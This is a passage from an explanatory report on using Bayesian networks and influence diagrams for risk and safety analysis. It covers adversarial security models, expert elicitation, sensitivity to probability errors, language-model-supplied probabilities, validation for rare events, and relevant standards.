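*Developing a Decision Analytic Framework Based on Influence Diagrams*, by McNaught and Zagorecki, illustrates the problem with a small model of security at a sporting event. When the threat level is high, the chance of an attempted attack is 10%. An attempt succeeds 25% of the time with traditional security and 5% of the time with new detectors. They then add costs and make the choice of security a decision, which turns the network into an influence diagram. At the high threat level, the expected cost is £2.6 million with traditional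 security and £1.5 million with detectors. At the low and medium levels, traditional security is cheaper.

These results are for a loss of £100 million from a successful attack, and costs of £0.1 million for traditional security and £1 million for detectors. At these figures, the detectors are worth buying if the chance of an attempt is above 4.5%. McNaught and Zagorecki say the challenge is estimating this chance, and suggest basing the estimate on the official threat level.

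But the chance of an attempt may also depend on the detectors. Suppose the attackers want to do as much damage as possible and could choose a second stadium with traditional security, where a successful attack would cost £60 million. Without detectors, they have a 25% chance of success at either stadium, so they prefer the first, where a successful attack would cost £100 million. If the first stadium installs detectors, they switch to the second. The expected loss from an attack is then 0.1 × 0.25 × 60 = £1.5 million, instead of the £0.5 million originally calculated, and the detectors save only £0.1 million overall, instead of £1.1 million.

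The manager of the first stadium would see none of this, because the risk there really has fallen. Adaptation can also help the defender. If the attackers give up altogether because of the detectors, the detectors save £1.6 million, which is more than the original model predicts.

### Modelling the attacker's choice

Supporters of using probability reply that an attack probability can express the defender's uncertainty about what attackers will do, rather than a fixed fact about the world, and that an analyst can give a different probability for each possible defence. This is a good answer in principle, but in practice experts have to predict how attackers would respond to every defence under consideration, including defences that nobody has tried.

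A model of the attacker's decision can help them do this consistently. Gregory Parnell, who had chaired the 2008 review, and his colleagues published one in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* in 2010. The defender first chooses how to prepare, the attackers then choose the agent and target that will do the most harm, and the defender responds. The model shows how attackers may move to whatever remains unprotected. It also assumes that they know enough to find the most harmful option, so it may lead a government to spend heavily on defending against attacks that real terrorists couldn't carry out or wouldn't want to.

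Ríos Insua, Ríos and Banks (2009) proposed a less pessimistic approach in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*. The defender puts probabilities on the attackers' preferences and beliefs, works out the best choice for each kind of attacker, and averages the results. In the stadium example, suppose there is a 70% chance that the attackers would switch and a 30% chance that they care only about the first stadium. The expected loss from an attack with detectors is 0.7 × £1.5 million + 0.3 × £0.5 million = £1.2 million, so the detectors save £0.4 million after their own cost is deducted. The defender now has to justify the 70%, which is still a guess, but intelligence might reveal whether the attackers would switch.

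Some Bayesian networks try to model such preferences in more detail. *APOLLO*, by Sticha, Buede and Rees, describes software that predicts a particular person's decisions from their personality, culture and situation. *A Bayesian Belief Network of Threat Anticipation and Terrorist Motivations*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes a model that covers people's reasons for turning to terrorism as well as threats to physical assets. Asking what leads people to attack is better than assuming a fixed attack rate, but these networks need numbers for motives that attackers have good reason to hide.

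Secrecy also causes problems for defenders. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks, Elicitation and Data Embedding for Secure Environments* (2024) explains that police need to run models of serious crime behind a firewall to avoid disclosing what they know and can do. Much of the relevant data also arrives only after the incident, too late to help with decisions during it. Publishing such a model in full would let outside researchers check it more easily, but it would also let criminals study it.

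Researchers can at least compare defences in simulation. *ICMCIS presentation by Maarten Vonk*, from the Dutch security institute HCSS, describes a Bayesian network for testing measures against hybrid threats, which combine military and non-military means. Its example is a cyber attack on critical infrastructure.

In 2025, some cyber security engineers took a narrower approach and calculated only the probability that an attempted attack would succeed. They left the probability of an attempt to intelligence specialists. This division of work is sensible because engineers can attack their own system repeatedly and count the successes, much as NASA deliberately created faults in its test bed. But if they use the result to decide which weakness to fix, they still have to consider whether attackers will switch to another.

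## How much do errors in the probabilities matter?

The probabilities in a Bayesian network are never exactly right. In diagnosis, small errors usually do little harm, although wrongly setting a probability to zero can rule out the correct answer. Errors matter more in estimates of accident risk, because the analyst has no evidence, like a patient's symptoms, that could outweigh them.

### Where the numbers go wrong

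Official records often cover different people from those the network will assess. The medical network QMR-DT, for example, took its base rates from hospital patients. Learning the probabilities from individual cases avoids this problem if the cases come from the kind of clinic where the network will be used, but there are rarely enough cases. Hepar II, a network for liver disease, has 2,139 probabilities, which its developers learned from the records of 699 patients in Warsaw. It covers 11 diseases, so there are about 64 patients per disease on average and far fewer for the rare ones.

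The simplest way to learn a table is to count. If none of the five patients in some row of the table had a fever, a plain count sets the probability of fever to zero. To avoid this, a program can start from an estimate and treat it as a number of imaginary patients:

p = (α × q + c) / (α + n).

Here q is the initial estimate, α is how many imaginary patients that estimate counts as, and c is how many of the n real patients had a fever. Suppose an expert says 20% and the modeller sets α at 10. If none of the five patients had a fever, the probability is 2/15, or 13%. If three did, it is 5/15, or 33%, instead of the 60% from counting alone. The expert's estimate would hardly matter with hundreds of patients, but with none the probability would simply be the expert's 20%.

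Experts can give a probability for anything, including things they know little about. A large table may also have too many numbers for them to think about carefully.

Elicitation also takes more time than many experts will give. For *Assessing Serious Spinal Pathology Using Bayesian Network Decision Support* (2023), Hill, Joyner and colleagues recruited 16 clinicians to build a network for dangerous causes of back pain. The clinicians had to choose the variables, score the links between them from 0 to 3, and then estimate probabilities. Eight missed a deadline and took no further part. The others supplied only parts of the probability tables, which the team planned to refine later with machine learning.

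### Testing the experts first

Roger Cooke's "classical model" deals with unreliable experts by testing them on questions with known answers. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe the procedure:

1. The analyst writes the questions that the model needs answered, plus about ten calibration questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the calibration questions, but the analyst does or soon will.
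2. For every question, each expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. She should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the high one.
3. The analyst scores each expert's statistical accuracy, which is the probability that someone whose percentages were right would do at least this badly by chance.
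4. The analyst also gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
5. The two scores multiplied together give the expert's weight. Experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst then averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights.

With ten calibration questions, an expert should expect one answer to fall outside her range. The probability that three or more do by chance is 7%. For four or more it is 1%, and for five or more it is 0.2%. The full score also depends on how many answers fall above and below her middle values. Accuracy scores differ between experts by factors of thousands or more, while information scores differ by a factor of about three, so precision can't make up for poor accuracy.

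One study used this method to estimate the damage from species that ships had brought into the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 calibration questions on matters such as fish catches. Their accuracy scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45, and only two experts received any weight. The weighted combination scored 0.93, compared with 0.04 when all nine counted equally. This comparison is biased in the method's favor because the study used the same 13 questions to set the weights and to test the result.

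Low individual scores like these are common. Of about 320 experts in 33 studies, only 87 scored above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. All the experts were established in their fields, so an expert's reputation is a poor guide to how good her probabilities are.

Much of the benefit seems to come simply from asking experts for ranges instead of single numbers. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared several ways of combining experts' opinions into one forecast. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights improved on combining their middle values by 46%, and weighting by performance raised the improvement to 65%. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, explains that some single-number guesses are wrong by enormous factors, so their average may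 never converge, however many experts the analyst adds.

The method still needs suitable experts and questions. *Aviation Risks with continuous/discrete non parametric BBNs* (Krugla, 2008) used the classical model with only one expert for the maintenance part of the air safety model CATS, so there were no other experts to weight. Good calibration questions are also hard to write for rare accidents. An engineer who can predict how many pumps will fail next year may still be poor at estimating the probability of a disaster that nobody has seen.

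### Which numbers need the most care?

Only some probabilities need to be estimated this carefully. Sensitivity analysis helps to find them by changing the inputs and seeing how far the answer moves. In the clinic example from the start of this report, a patient with the symptom has a 15.5% chance of having condition A. The model assumes that A causes the symptom with probability 0.9. If the true figure is between 0.8 and 1, the answer stays between 14% and 17%. The model also assumes that the base rate of A is 1%. If the true rate is between 0.5% and 2%, the answer ranges from 8% to 27%, so the doctor should check the base rate first.

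It isn't always obvious which probabilities matter. In *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, Chan and Darwiche point out that small changes to one probability can significantly change an answer, even in realistic networks. They also prove limits on how large the effect can be.

Changing one probability at a time doesn't show what happens when all of them are somewhat wrong, so researchers add random errors to many at once and rerun the same cases. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (2013) describes such a test for the lymph-node program.

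### Adding noise to a medical network

Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues report the best-known experiment of this kind in *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*. Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues summarise it and try to explain the result in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (2013; first presented in 1996).

They used three parts of a large medical network called CPCS, covering two, three and four diseases of the liver and bile ducts. The largest part had 245 nodes. To add an error to a probability p, they converted it to log₁₀[p/(1 − p)], added a random number with a standard deviation of σ, and converted the result back to a probability. At σ = 1, a typical error multiplies or divides the odds by ten, which turns a probability of 80% into 98% or 29%.

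They tried σ = 1, 2 and 3. They added the errors separately to the priors, to the links between causes and effects, and to the leaks (the probabilities that a finding appears without any listed cause). This gave 273 networks, including the three originals, and 291,200 runs. For each run, they recorded the probability that the network assigned to each disease's true state, present or absent.

The average fell only modestly, even with very large errors. Errors in the links were the most harmful and mainly caused missed diseases, while errors in the leaks mainly caused false positives.

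Henrion and colleagues give two main reasons for this robustness. One is that a full set of findings is usually such strong evidence that the resulting probability is close to 0 or 1, where even a large error in the odds makes little difference. The other is that errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average probability given to the truth. Suppose that 70% of patients with certain findings have the disease, and that program A gives each of them a 70% probability of disease. On average, it gives the truth a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Program B gives 100% to a random half of these patients and 40% to the rest, and its average is also 0.58.

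But the average doesn't show that a doctor who acts on whichever answer is more likely would do much worse with program B. With A, she always assumes the disease is present and is right 70% of the time. With B, she assumes it is absent for half of the patients and is right about only 30% of them, so her overall success rate falls to 50%.

The results also call for caution because the researchers generated the test cases from CPCS itself, which made its structure and original probabilities correct by definition. In *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, Kipersztok and Wang (2001) argue that differences in sensitivity found by adding noise may be valid only while the noisy values cluster around a single peak. At σ = 1 and above, the values pile up near 0 and 1 instead. The CPCS experiment used no smaller errors, so its finding that links matter most is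 less secure than it looks.

### Tests on real patients

Agnieszka Onisko, who developed Hepar II, and Marek Druzdzel tested the network on real patients. With the original probabilities, its most probable diagnosis was correct 59.5% of the time, and the correct disease was among its top four 84% of the time.

*Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters* (2024) first repeated the CPCS experiment on Hepar II. Adding errors raised the average probability of the true diagnosis, probably because the errors tended to raise the low base rates of the diseases. But in individual patients, the errors changed which disease was most probable. Measured by the number of correct diagnoses instead, Hepar II and seven other medical networks got worse as the errors grew.

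Errors with σ below about 0.2 had little effect. At that level, a typical error turns 20% into 28% or 14%, so an expert's roughly correct estimates are good enough for this purpose. Errors in the probabilities for laboratory results and disease nodes did the most harm, which suggests spending the most time on those.

They also simulated experts who are too sure or not sure enough. Overconfidence did the least harm and underconfidence the most. But their method made the simulated expert too sure of the state that really was the most likely, while real experts can be too sure of the wrong one. The simulated underconfidence could also reverse an expert's opinion instead of just weakening it. At σ = 0.5, a typical error turns 70% and 30% into 42% and 58%. Counting correct diagnoses also ignores whether the program gave a diagnosis a probability of 80% or 99%, which may decide whether a risky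 treatment is worthwhile.

### The damage done by false zeros

In *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy*, Onisko and Druzdzel rounded Hepar II's probabilities more and more coarsely. They then repeated the test after replacing every zero with a very small number.

| Possible values after rounding | Probabilities equal to zero | Correct diagnoses | Correct diagnoses with zeros replaced |
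|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 0.01 | 5% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Steps of 0.1 | 19% | 29.5% | 58.2% |
| Steps of 0.2 | 28% | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| 0, 0.5 or 1 | 49% | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| 0 or 1 | 68% | 16.1% | 47.9% |

Rounding the probabilities to one decimal place halved the accuracy, and nearly all of that loss came from small probabilities that became zero. If 4% of patients with a disease have a certain symptom and someone rounds this to zero, the program will rule out the disease in every patient with the symptom, whatever the other tests show. A false zero in QMR-DT ruled out a hormone disorder in a man who had one.

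With the zeros replaced, Hepar II still got nearly half of its diagnoses right when every probability was practically 0 or 1. The choice of replacement (0.0001, 0.001 or 0.01) made little difference. An expert should never enter zero for something that is merely rare, but she needn't worry much about how rare it is, at least for diagnosis.

*Bayesian Network Classifiers with Reduced Precision Parameters* says that people commonly expect errors to be harmless when the probabilities aren't too close to 0 or 1 and one answer is clearly more probable than the others. The Hepar II results fit the first condition well.

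### When the diagram is wrong

A network that leaves out a cause or treats related events as independent can't be relied on, even if its probabilities are perfect. In the clinic example, leaving out other causes of the symptom made condition A look certain when its true probability was about 48%. Ignoring a flood that could disable two pumps at once made their joint failure look 11 times rarer than it was.

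In *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Errors in Their Structure*, Onisko and Druzdzel (2024) removed nodes one at a time from eight medical networks. After each removal, they relearned the tables from the patient records and measured the AUC, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. They first tried counting correct diagnoses, but the count hardly changed for most of the networks. A program that always gives the most common diagnosis can be accurate but useless. For example, if a cancer affects one person in a million, always answering "absent" is 99.9999% accurate.

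In a network for interpreting fetal heartbeat recordings, removing the most informative 20% of the nodes lowered the AUC from 0.94 to 0.83, and removing 40% lowered it to 0.64. Most of the networks tested could lose 10–20% of their nodes with little effect, but three got worse immediately when the most informative nodes were removed first. Removing arrows did less harm at first, with little effect at about 10% in all but one network, but the damage was clear by 30–40%.

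Onisko and Druzdzel recommend getting the structure right first and worrying less about precise numbers, and Henrion and colleagues reached much the same conclusion. The advice is sensible, although there is no common scale for comparing the loss of a fifth of the nodes with a given amount of noise. The experiment may understate the harm from missing nodes in safety models. Relearning the tables from records gave each damaged network the best numbers for its remaining structure, but people who model rare accidents have no such records.

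### Can language models supply the numbers?

Researchers have recently tried using large language models in place of experts to draw networks and fill in their probability tables. In *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 the names, descriptions and distributions of the variables in several well-known networks and asked it for all the arrows at once. They counted the arrows that had to be added, removed or reversed to match the published network, and averaged this count over five attempts. They also tested programs that learn the arrows from 100 cases.

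| Network | Arrows in the published network | Errors by o3, without data | Fewest errors by a program using 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 0 | 5.7 |
| CHILD (heart disease in babies) | 25 | 21.6 | 20.0 |
| Insurance (car insurance) | 52 | 35.6 | 48.9 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 41.8 | 42.7 |

A diagram with no arrows would have as many errors as the published network has arrows. By that standard, o3 did well on Insurance but barely better than an empty diagram on CHILD and Alarm. The learning programs weren't much better, since 100 cases is very little data. o3's perfect score on Asia is hard to interpret because Asia is a standard textbook example that o3 had probably seen in training. However, Zhang and colleagues tested for memorisation and concluded that their method's gains came from reasoning.

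In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025), Nafar, Venable and colleagues kept the published diagrams of 80 networks and asked language models for the probabilities. Most of the models came closer to the published probabilities than a baseline that made every state equally likely, and GPT-4o did best overall.

The estimates were most useful when used as a starting point, the q in the formula for imaginary patients. On nine classification tasks with only ten cases to learn from, they raised the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, from 0.63 to 0.70, and from 0.69 to 0.72 for naive Bayes models. With all the data, the scores rose from 0.71 to 0.72, and from 0.70 to 0.73 for naive Bayes, but these gains were not statistically significant.

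Equal probabilities are a weak baseline, and Nafar and colleagues warn that beating them doesn't make a language model fit for safety-critical work. A published table may also be an expert's guess, so matching it doesn't prove that the number is right. One of the networks on which the models did worst predicts dust explosions in factories, and it resembles the risk models in this reference much more than a typical medical network does. The language models dated from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones may do better, but general ability may not be enough, since o3 and another reasoning model gave worse estimates than their simpler counterparts.

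### Why risk estimates are more fragile

The noise and rounding experiments above all tested diagnosis. Henrion and colleagues warned that networks used for prediction might be more sensitive, and simple arithmetic shows why.

Suppose a patient's test results are 10,000 times as likely if the patient has a disease as if they don't. If the base rate is 1%, the patient has a 99% chance of having the disease. If the true base rate is only 0.1%, the chance is still 91%, and the doctor would probably do the same thing. The error makes little difference because the evidence is so strong. If the results were only 100 times as likely with the disease, the same error would matter a great deal, since correcting it would lower the chance from 50% to 9%.

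Now suppose a dangerous fault occurs on one flight in 10,000, the crew misses it one time in ten, and the backup system then fails one time in 100. Multiplying these gives one accident in 10 million flights. If the backup really fails one time in ten, the true rate is one in a million. The estimate is wrong by the same factor of ten as the backup's failure rate, and there are no test results to correct it. In Hepar II, replacing the zeros with 0.01 instead of 0.0001 barely affected the diagnoses, but the same change to a probability in this chain would multiply the estimated accident rate by 100.

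An error in one estimate matters less when the result is a total over many kinds of accident. If one kind makes up 1% of the estimated total and its true value is ten times the estimate, correcting it raises the total by only 9%. Analysts can therefore concentrate on the kinds that contribute most to the estimated total, but this overlooks any kind that was left out or wrongly judged negligible.

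Whether an error matters also depends on the decision. If a safety measure costs £1 million and a model's estimate of its value is £50 million, it is worth buying even if the estimate is ten times too high. With an estimate of £3 million, the same error would mean that the measure cost more than it was worth.

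## How can a model be tested when the events are rare?

If a model's estimate of an accident rate is ten times too low, the accident record should eventually show the error, but for very rare accidents that can take longer than the system will be in use.

Suppose something goes wrong with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after a clean record an analyst can be 95% confident that the true rate is below

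p = 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct could still have a true rate of almost 3%. The rule works well when there are more than about 30 trials.

Showing that a rate is below 1 in 100 million therefore takes about 300 million clean trials. Whether that is feasible depends on what counts as a trial. *The Use of Bayesian Networks in Critical Applications* (Hawkins and McDermid, 2005) mentions an automated taxi project with a target of less than one critical error per 100 million seconds. One taxi would have to drive for nine and a half years without a critical error to show this, but 100 taxis driving around the clock could do it in five weeks. Critical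 systems in airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this would take 1,000 aircraft over 340 years of continuous flight without such a failure.

That requirement is not excessive. A system that only just meets it would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

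They also look at the problem from the point of view of an assessor who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the program will run for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance of running for another million. An assessor who wants a 50% chance of a million hours, but can test for only 1,000, must already believe before the test that the program can run that long.

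If the program fails, fixing it doesn't simply restore the earlier confidence, because the fix may have introduced a new fault. Progress also slows, since the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system, making the average time between failures 3.6 times longer took nearly 12 times as much total running time.

Ruling out a large error takes less data than confirming an estimate. If a model predicts one accident in 10 million flights, 3 million flights without an accident would make a rate above one in a million implausible. Confirming that the rate is no higher than the prediction would take 30 million accident-free flights.

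### What to enter when nothing has failed

A modeller who has no recorded failures in n trials might enter 3/n in the network as a cautious estimate of the failure rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such estimates makes the result even more cautious. Suppose two independent backups have each worked 100 times without failing. Multiplying their limits of 3% gives a joint failure rate of 9 in 10,000. But if every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the true joint rate is at least that high is less than 1%, compared with about 5% for each limit alone.

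Such caution can also lead to a worse decision. Suppose an old device is known to fail 3% of the time, and a new one has worked in all of its 50 trials. The limit for the new device is 6%, so a manager who compares the two figures will keep the old one, even though the new one has the better record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being candid instead of conservative, which means using everything known about the device to form a prior and keeping the full range of uncertainty in the calculation. This avoids a built-in bias, but with so few trials the answer will depend heavily on the prior.

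### Substitutes for a track record

Modellers who can't wait for accidents have to check the model in other ways.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Missing causes, effects in the wrong direction | That the experts' shared beliefs are true |
| Comparison with other models | Slips, and assumptions that change the answer | That the models don't share a mistake |
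| Reproducing past cases | Accidents that the model can't account for | That it can predict new kinds of accident |
| Testing the parts that have data | Wrong numbers in those parts | That the parts fit together correctly |

The developers of the air safety model CATS relied on checks like these. *Network Engineering for Complex Belief Networks (2013)* stresses that an evaluation should aim to find problems on which the model fails, not to show that it works.

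The modeller needs to test the model on uneventful days as well as past accidents. A high risk for nine out of ten past accidents is no evidence that the model works if it also gives a high risk for nine out of ten uneventful days. The test is also much weaker if the modeller used the same accidents to estimate the model's probabilities.

Experts need to understand a model to review it. *A framework to present Bayesian networks to domain experts and potential users*, which Marsh co-wrote, notes that the assumptions behind most networks are clear only to their developers. It proposes recording the evidence for and against each part of a network, and the factors its developers left out, so that a doctor or lawyer can criticise the model without knowing the mathematics.

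The most promising substitute is to test the parts of a system, which can fail often even when the whole system rarely does. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving (2025)* describes a method that fills in a network's probability tables from separate sets of data, then uses the network to estimate the remaining risk of a driving system. Developers accept the design if the estimate is below the tolerated level. Because the network is then part of the evidence for safety, someone has to validate it too.

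It is harder to test how the parts combine. For example, engineers sometimes have two teams write separate versions of a critical program, hoping that the two won't fail at the same time. Suppose 1% of situations are difficult, and in those each version has a 10% chance of failing, whether or not the other fails. Neither version fails in any other situation. Each version then fails once in 1,000 situations. If the failures were independent across all situations, both versions would fail together once in a million, but they do so once in 10,000 because the same situations are difficult for both. Testing each version separately would never reveal this. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments, separately written versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

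Littlewood and Strigini calculate that combining several kinds of evidence is only modestly better than relying on one. Even a developer's good record and a long test without failures are not enough together to show that a system meets the highest reliability requirements.

### A checklist from psychology

Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013), in *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks*, offer a more systematic set of checks. They had built a network with Australian customs officials to model how long arriving passengers take to get through an airport. For their checks, they borrowed seven kinds of validity from psychometrics, the study of how to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence.

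| Kind of validity | Question for the modeller | Airport example |
|---|---|---|
| Nomological | Does the model fit in with published research? | Research on terminals and security |
| Face | Does it look right to experts? | Slow baggage delivery delays passengers |
| Content | Does it include everything relevant? | Factors that regulators consider important |
| Concurrent | Do its parts match the same parts of related models? | A customer satisfaction model for the same airport |
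| Convergent | Does it resemble models of similar systems? | Cargo passing through a seaport |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from models of different systems? | Students progressing through school |
| Predictive | Does it behave like the real system? | If nobody arrives, nobody gets processed |

One recommendation is to check the diagram, the states of the nodes and the probabilities separately before looking at how the whole network behaves. This can catch simple mistakes. For example, if a node's only states are "above twelve people" and "below twelve people", the network cannot represent exactly twelve.

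The most common check is to ask the experts who built a network whether it looks right. Pitchforth and Mengersen consider this the weakest check, since experts rarely disagree with their own judgement. They suggest having the network reviewed only by experts who did not help build it. These reviewers can also try to pick out the real network from versions with altered arrows or probabilities. If they can't, the details that the original experts supplied may not reflect what experts in the field generally believe.

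Most of the seven checks compare the network with opinions or other models. A network whose estimated accident rate is ten times too low could pass them all if the experts also expect too few accidents. Even for predictive validity, Pitchforth and Mengersen allow modellers without data to compare the network with a hypothetical model, drawn from case studies for example. This can expose odd behaviour, but the hypothetical model may be wrong too. They describe validity as a matter of accumulating evidence rather than passing or failing outright.

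Pitchforth, Wu and Mengersen then applied the framework to a model of a real terminal in *Applying a validation framework to a working airport terminal model* (2014). An airport suits this test because staff can time passengers and see whether a network that passes the other checks also predicts well. Most modellers would have to organise such checks themselves. In 2020, the team behind the intelligence analysis system *BARD* noted that the common Bayesian network programs did not support this kind of structured expert review.

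### The fire detector

A safety-critical network may also have to trigger an action without waiting for a person to interpret its output. Hawkins and McDermid give the example of a simple fire detector, with illustrative probabilities. One node represents whether there is a fire, and arrows run from it to four unreliable sensors.

Before any readings, the probability of a fire is 10%. If all four sensors report no fire, it falls to 0.034%, and Hawkins and McDermid consider it probably safe to conclude that there is no fire. If the flame sensor reports a fire, the probability is 11.8%. Concluding "no fire" would then be wrong about 12% of the time, which is unacceptable, but concluding "fire" would be wrong about 88% of the time, and setting off the extinguishing system unnecessarily can cause damage and endanger people nearby.

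More accurate probabilities wouldn't remove this problem, because 11.8% may be correct. Hawkins and McDermid therefore suggest choosing the action with the best expected consequences instead of deciding whether there is a fire. Their method, a partially observable Markov decision process, also lets the system wait for more evidence.

A standard puzzle illustrates when to gather more evidence before acting. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a reward is behind the other. The player gains 10 for opening the right door, loses 100 for opening the tiger's door, and loses 1 each time she listens. Listening identifies the correct door 85% of the time. Opening a door at random is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45, so it is better to listen. After hearing the tiger once, she is 85% sure where it is, and opening the other door is still worth −6.5. After hearing it twice on the same side, she is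 97% sure, and opening the other door is worth about 6.7. The best long-run policy is to keep listening until she has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If her hearing were less accurate, she would have to listen for longer.

For the fire detector, Hawkins and McDermid suggest example values of +10 for putting out a fire, −100 for missing one, −30 for needless suppression and −1 for waiting. They give no value for correctly doing nothing, so the table uses 0. Its figures are also based on the assumption that waiting brings a perfectly reliable reading.

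| Action | If there is a fire | If there is no fire | Expected value at 11.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress now | +10 | −30 | −25.3 |
| Do nothing | −100 | 0 | −11.8 |
| Wait, then act correctly | +9 | −1 | +0.2 |

If waiting isn't possible, suppression is better than doing nothing when

10p − 30(1 − p) > −100p,

which means when p is above 30/140, or about 21%. At 11.8%, doing nothing is better than suppressing, but waiting is much better than either. Real readings are less reliable than this, and a real fire grows in the meantime, so the advantage of waiting would be smaller.

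This is a sensible way to act on an uncertain answer, but it adds numbers that need checking. If the loss from needless suppression is 10 instead of 30, the threshold drops from 21% to about 8%, and the system should suppress at 11.8% if it can't wait. Hawkins and McDermid acknowledge that the values are crucial and that finding suitable ones needs more research.

They argue that the main task is then to get accurate figures for the sensors, which is difficult but achievable. Engineers can light test fires instead of waiting for real ones. But the 3/n limit still applies, so showing that a sensor misses fewer than one fire in 1,000 would take about 3,000 test fires without a miss. Sensors also deteriorate, so Hawkins and McDermid suggest adding a node for each sensor's condition, which the network would update as the readings drift from its predictions.

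In the example, the evidence raises the probability of a fire only from 10% to 11.8%, so the result depends almost entirely on the prior. If the prior were 0.1%, the same evidence would raise the probability to only about 0.12%. Test fires can't supply the prior, because it depends on how often real fires start.

Hawkins and McDermid also leave open whether the method would work for larger networks. Even for the two doors, the calculation had to extend 56 steps ahead before the policy settled into its simple form. A building with many rooms, sensors and types of fire would be far more complicated.

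### When the evidence doesn't fit the model

A network can also give a confident answer about a case that it was never meant to cover. A program for monitoring pregnancy from blood tests will produce probabilities for a man's blood, and nothing in them need look wrong. Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, devised a warning for such cases. For findings e1 to en, they calculate

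conflict = log₂ [P(e1) × P(e2) × … × P(en) / P(e1, e2, …, en)].

The top of the fraction is the probability that the findings would occur together if they were unrelated, and the bottom is the model's probability that they occur together. Findings with a common cause should occur together more often than if they were unrelated, so the result should be negative. A positive result suggests that something is wrong. For example, suppose two findings each occur in 10% of patients. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in 1%. The conflict is −2.3 if the model's figure is 5%, and +3.3 if it is 0.1%.

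Jensen and colleagues tried this on the part of the nerve-and-muscle network MUNIN that covers a muscle in the thumb. They asked Steen Andreassen, who had built the model, for a full set of normal findings, and were surprised to get a conflict of 23.3, which meant the findings were about ten million times less probable together than if they had been unrelated. The team split the total into contributions from different parts of the network and traced the conflict to one measurement, which Andreassen had given as 200 microvolts instead of 540. With the correct value, the conflict fell to −1.5.

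The calculation takes almost no extra computation, because the cluster method already produces the probabilities it uses. MUNIN's earlier check used extra states labelled "other", but their probabilities were hard to set because nobody could say how likely a finding was given an unspecified cause.

An unusual case can also cause a high conflict value even when the model and the findings are correct. In another story about Mr. Holmes, his burglar alarm is ringing, but a seismometer in his house shows no vibration from an earthquake or an intruder, which gives a conflict of 4.5. A flood could explain both findings, but floods are so rare that adding them to the network, with a probability of one in 1,000, leaves the conflict at 4.5.

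Jensen and colleagues therefore check whether some hypothesis H in the model could account for the conflict. It can if

log₂ [P(H | findings) / P(H)] > conflict.

The findings raise the probability of a flood from 0.1% to about 5%. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities is 5.6, which is more than 4.5, so a flood could explain the findings. Holmes looks out of the window and sees heavy rain, which raises the probability of a flood to 84%.

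This works only if someone has thought to include floods. Jensen and colleagues also say that more work is needed to understand how seriously to take a particular positive value. And a low value doesn't show that the network's probabilities are right, since wrong findings may happen to fit the model. The measure is most useful for diagnosis and monitoring, where there are several findings to compare. There may not be any to compare when estimating how often a new system will fail.

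### What the standards require

International standards allow the use of Bayesian networks but give little guidance on how to prove that one is safe to rely on. IEC 31010, the main standard on risk assessment techniques, includes Bayesian networks and influence diagrams but does not recommend any technique as effective for a particular purpose. IEC's *Risk assessment standards* still lists the 2019 edition, and Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021) adopts the same text.

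Its list of limitations includes reliance on expert judgement and the risk that a network will give a believable answer even when a user has entered mistakes. It suggests testing extreme cases to find such mistakes. It also asks analysts to verify and validate their results "where practicable", which can include an independent review, and warns that an event that has never happened may still happen soon. None of this guidance sets a minimum accuracy for a network.

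The standards for safety-critical software are stricter, but they were written for ordinary programs. *The Assurance of Bayesian Networks for Mission Critical Systems* (Douthwaite, 2018) found no published account of a system based on a Bayesian network in a directly safety-critical role, and no guidance on how much evidence such a system would need.

These standards focus on code, but a network's behaviour depends mainly on its diagram and tables. For the most critical aircraft software, DO-178C requires tests that thoroughly exercise the conditions and decisions in the code. The same code can run a good network or one whose table wrongly gives a possible event zero probability, so both could pass these tests. DO-178C and the general safety standard IEC 61508 also assume that developers can write detailed requirements early, but the developers of a network often learn what data and structure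 they need only by building and testing it.

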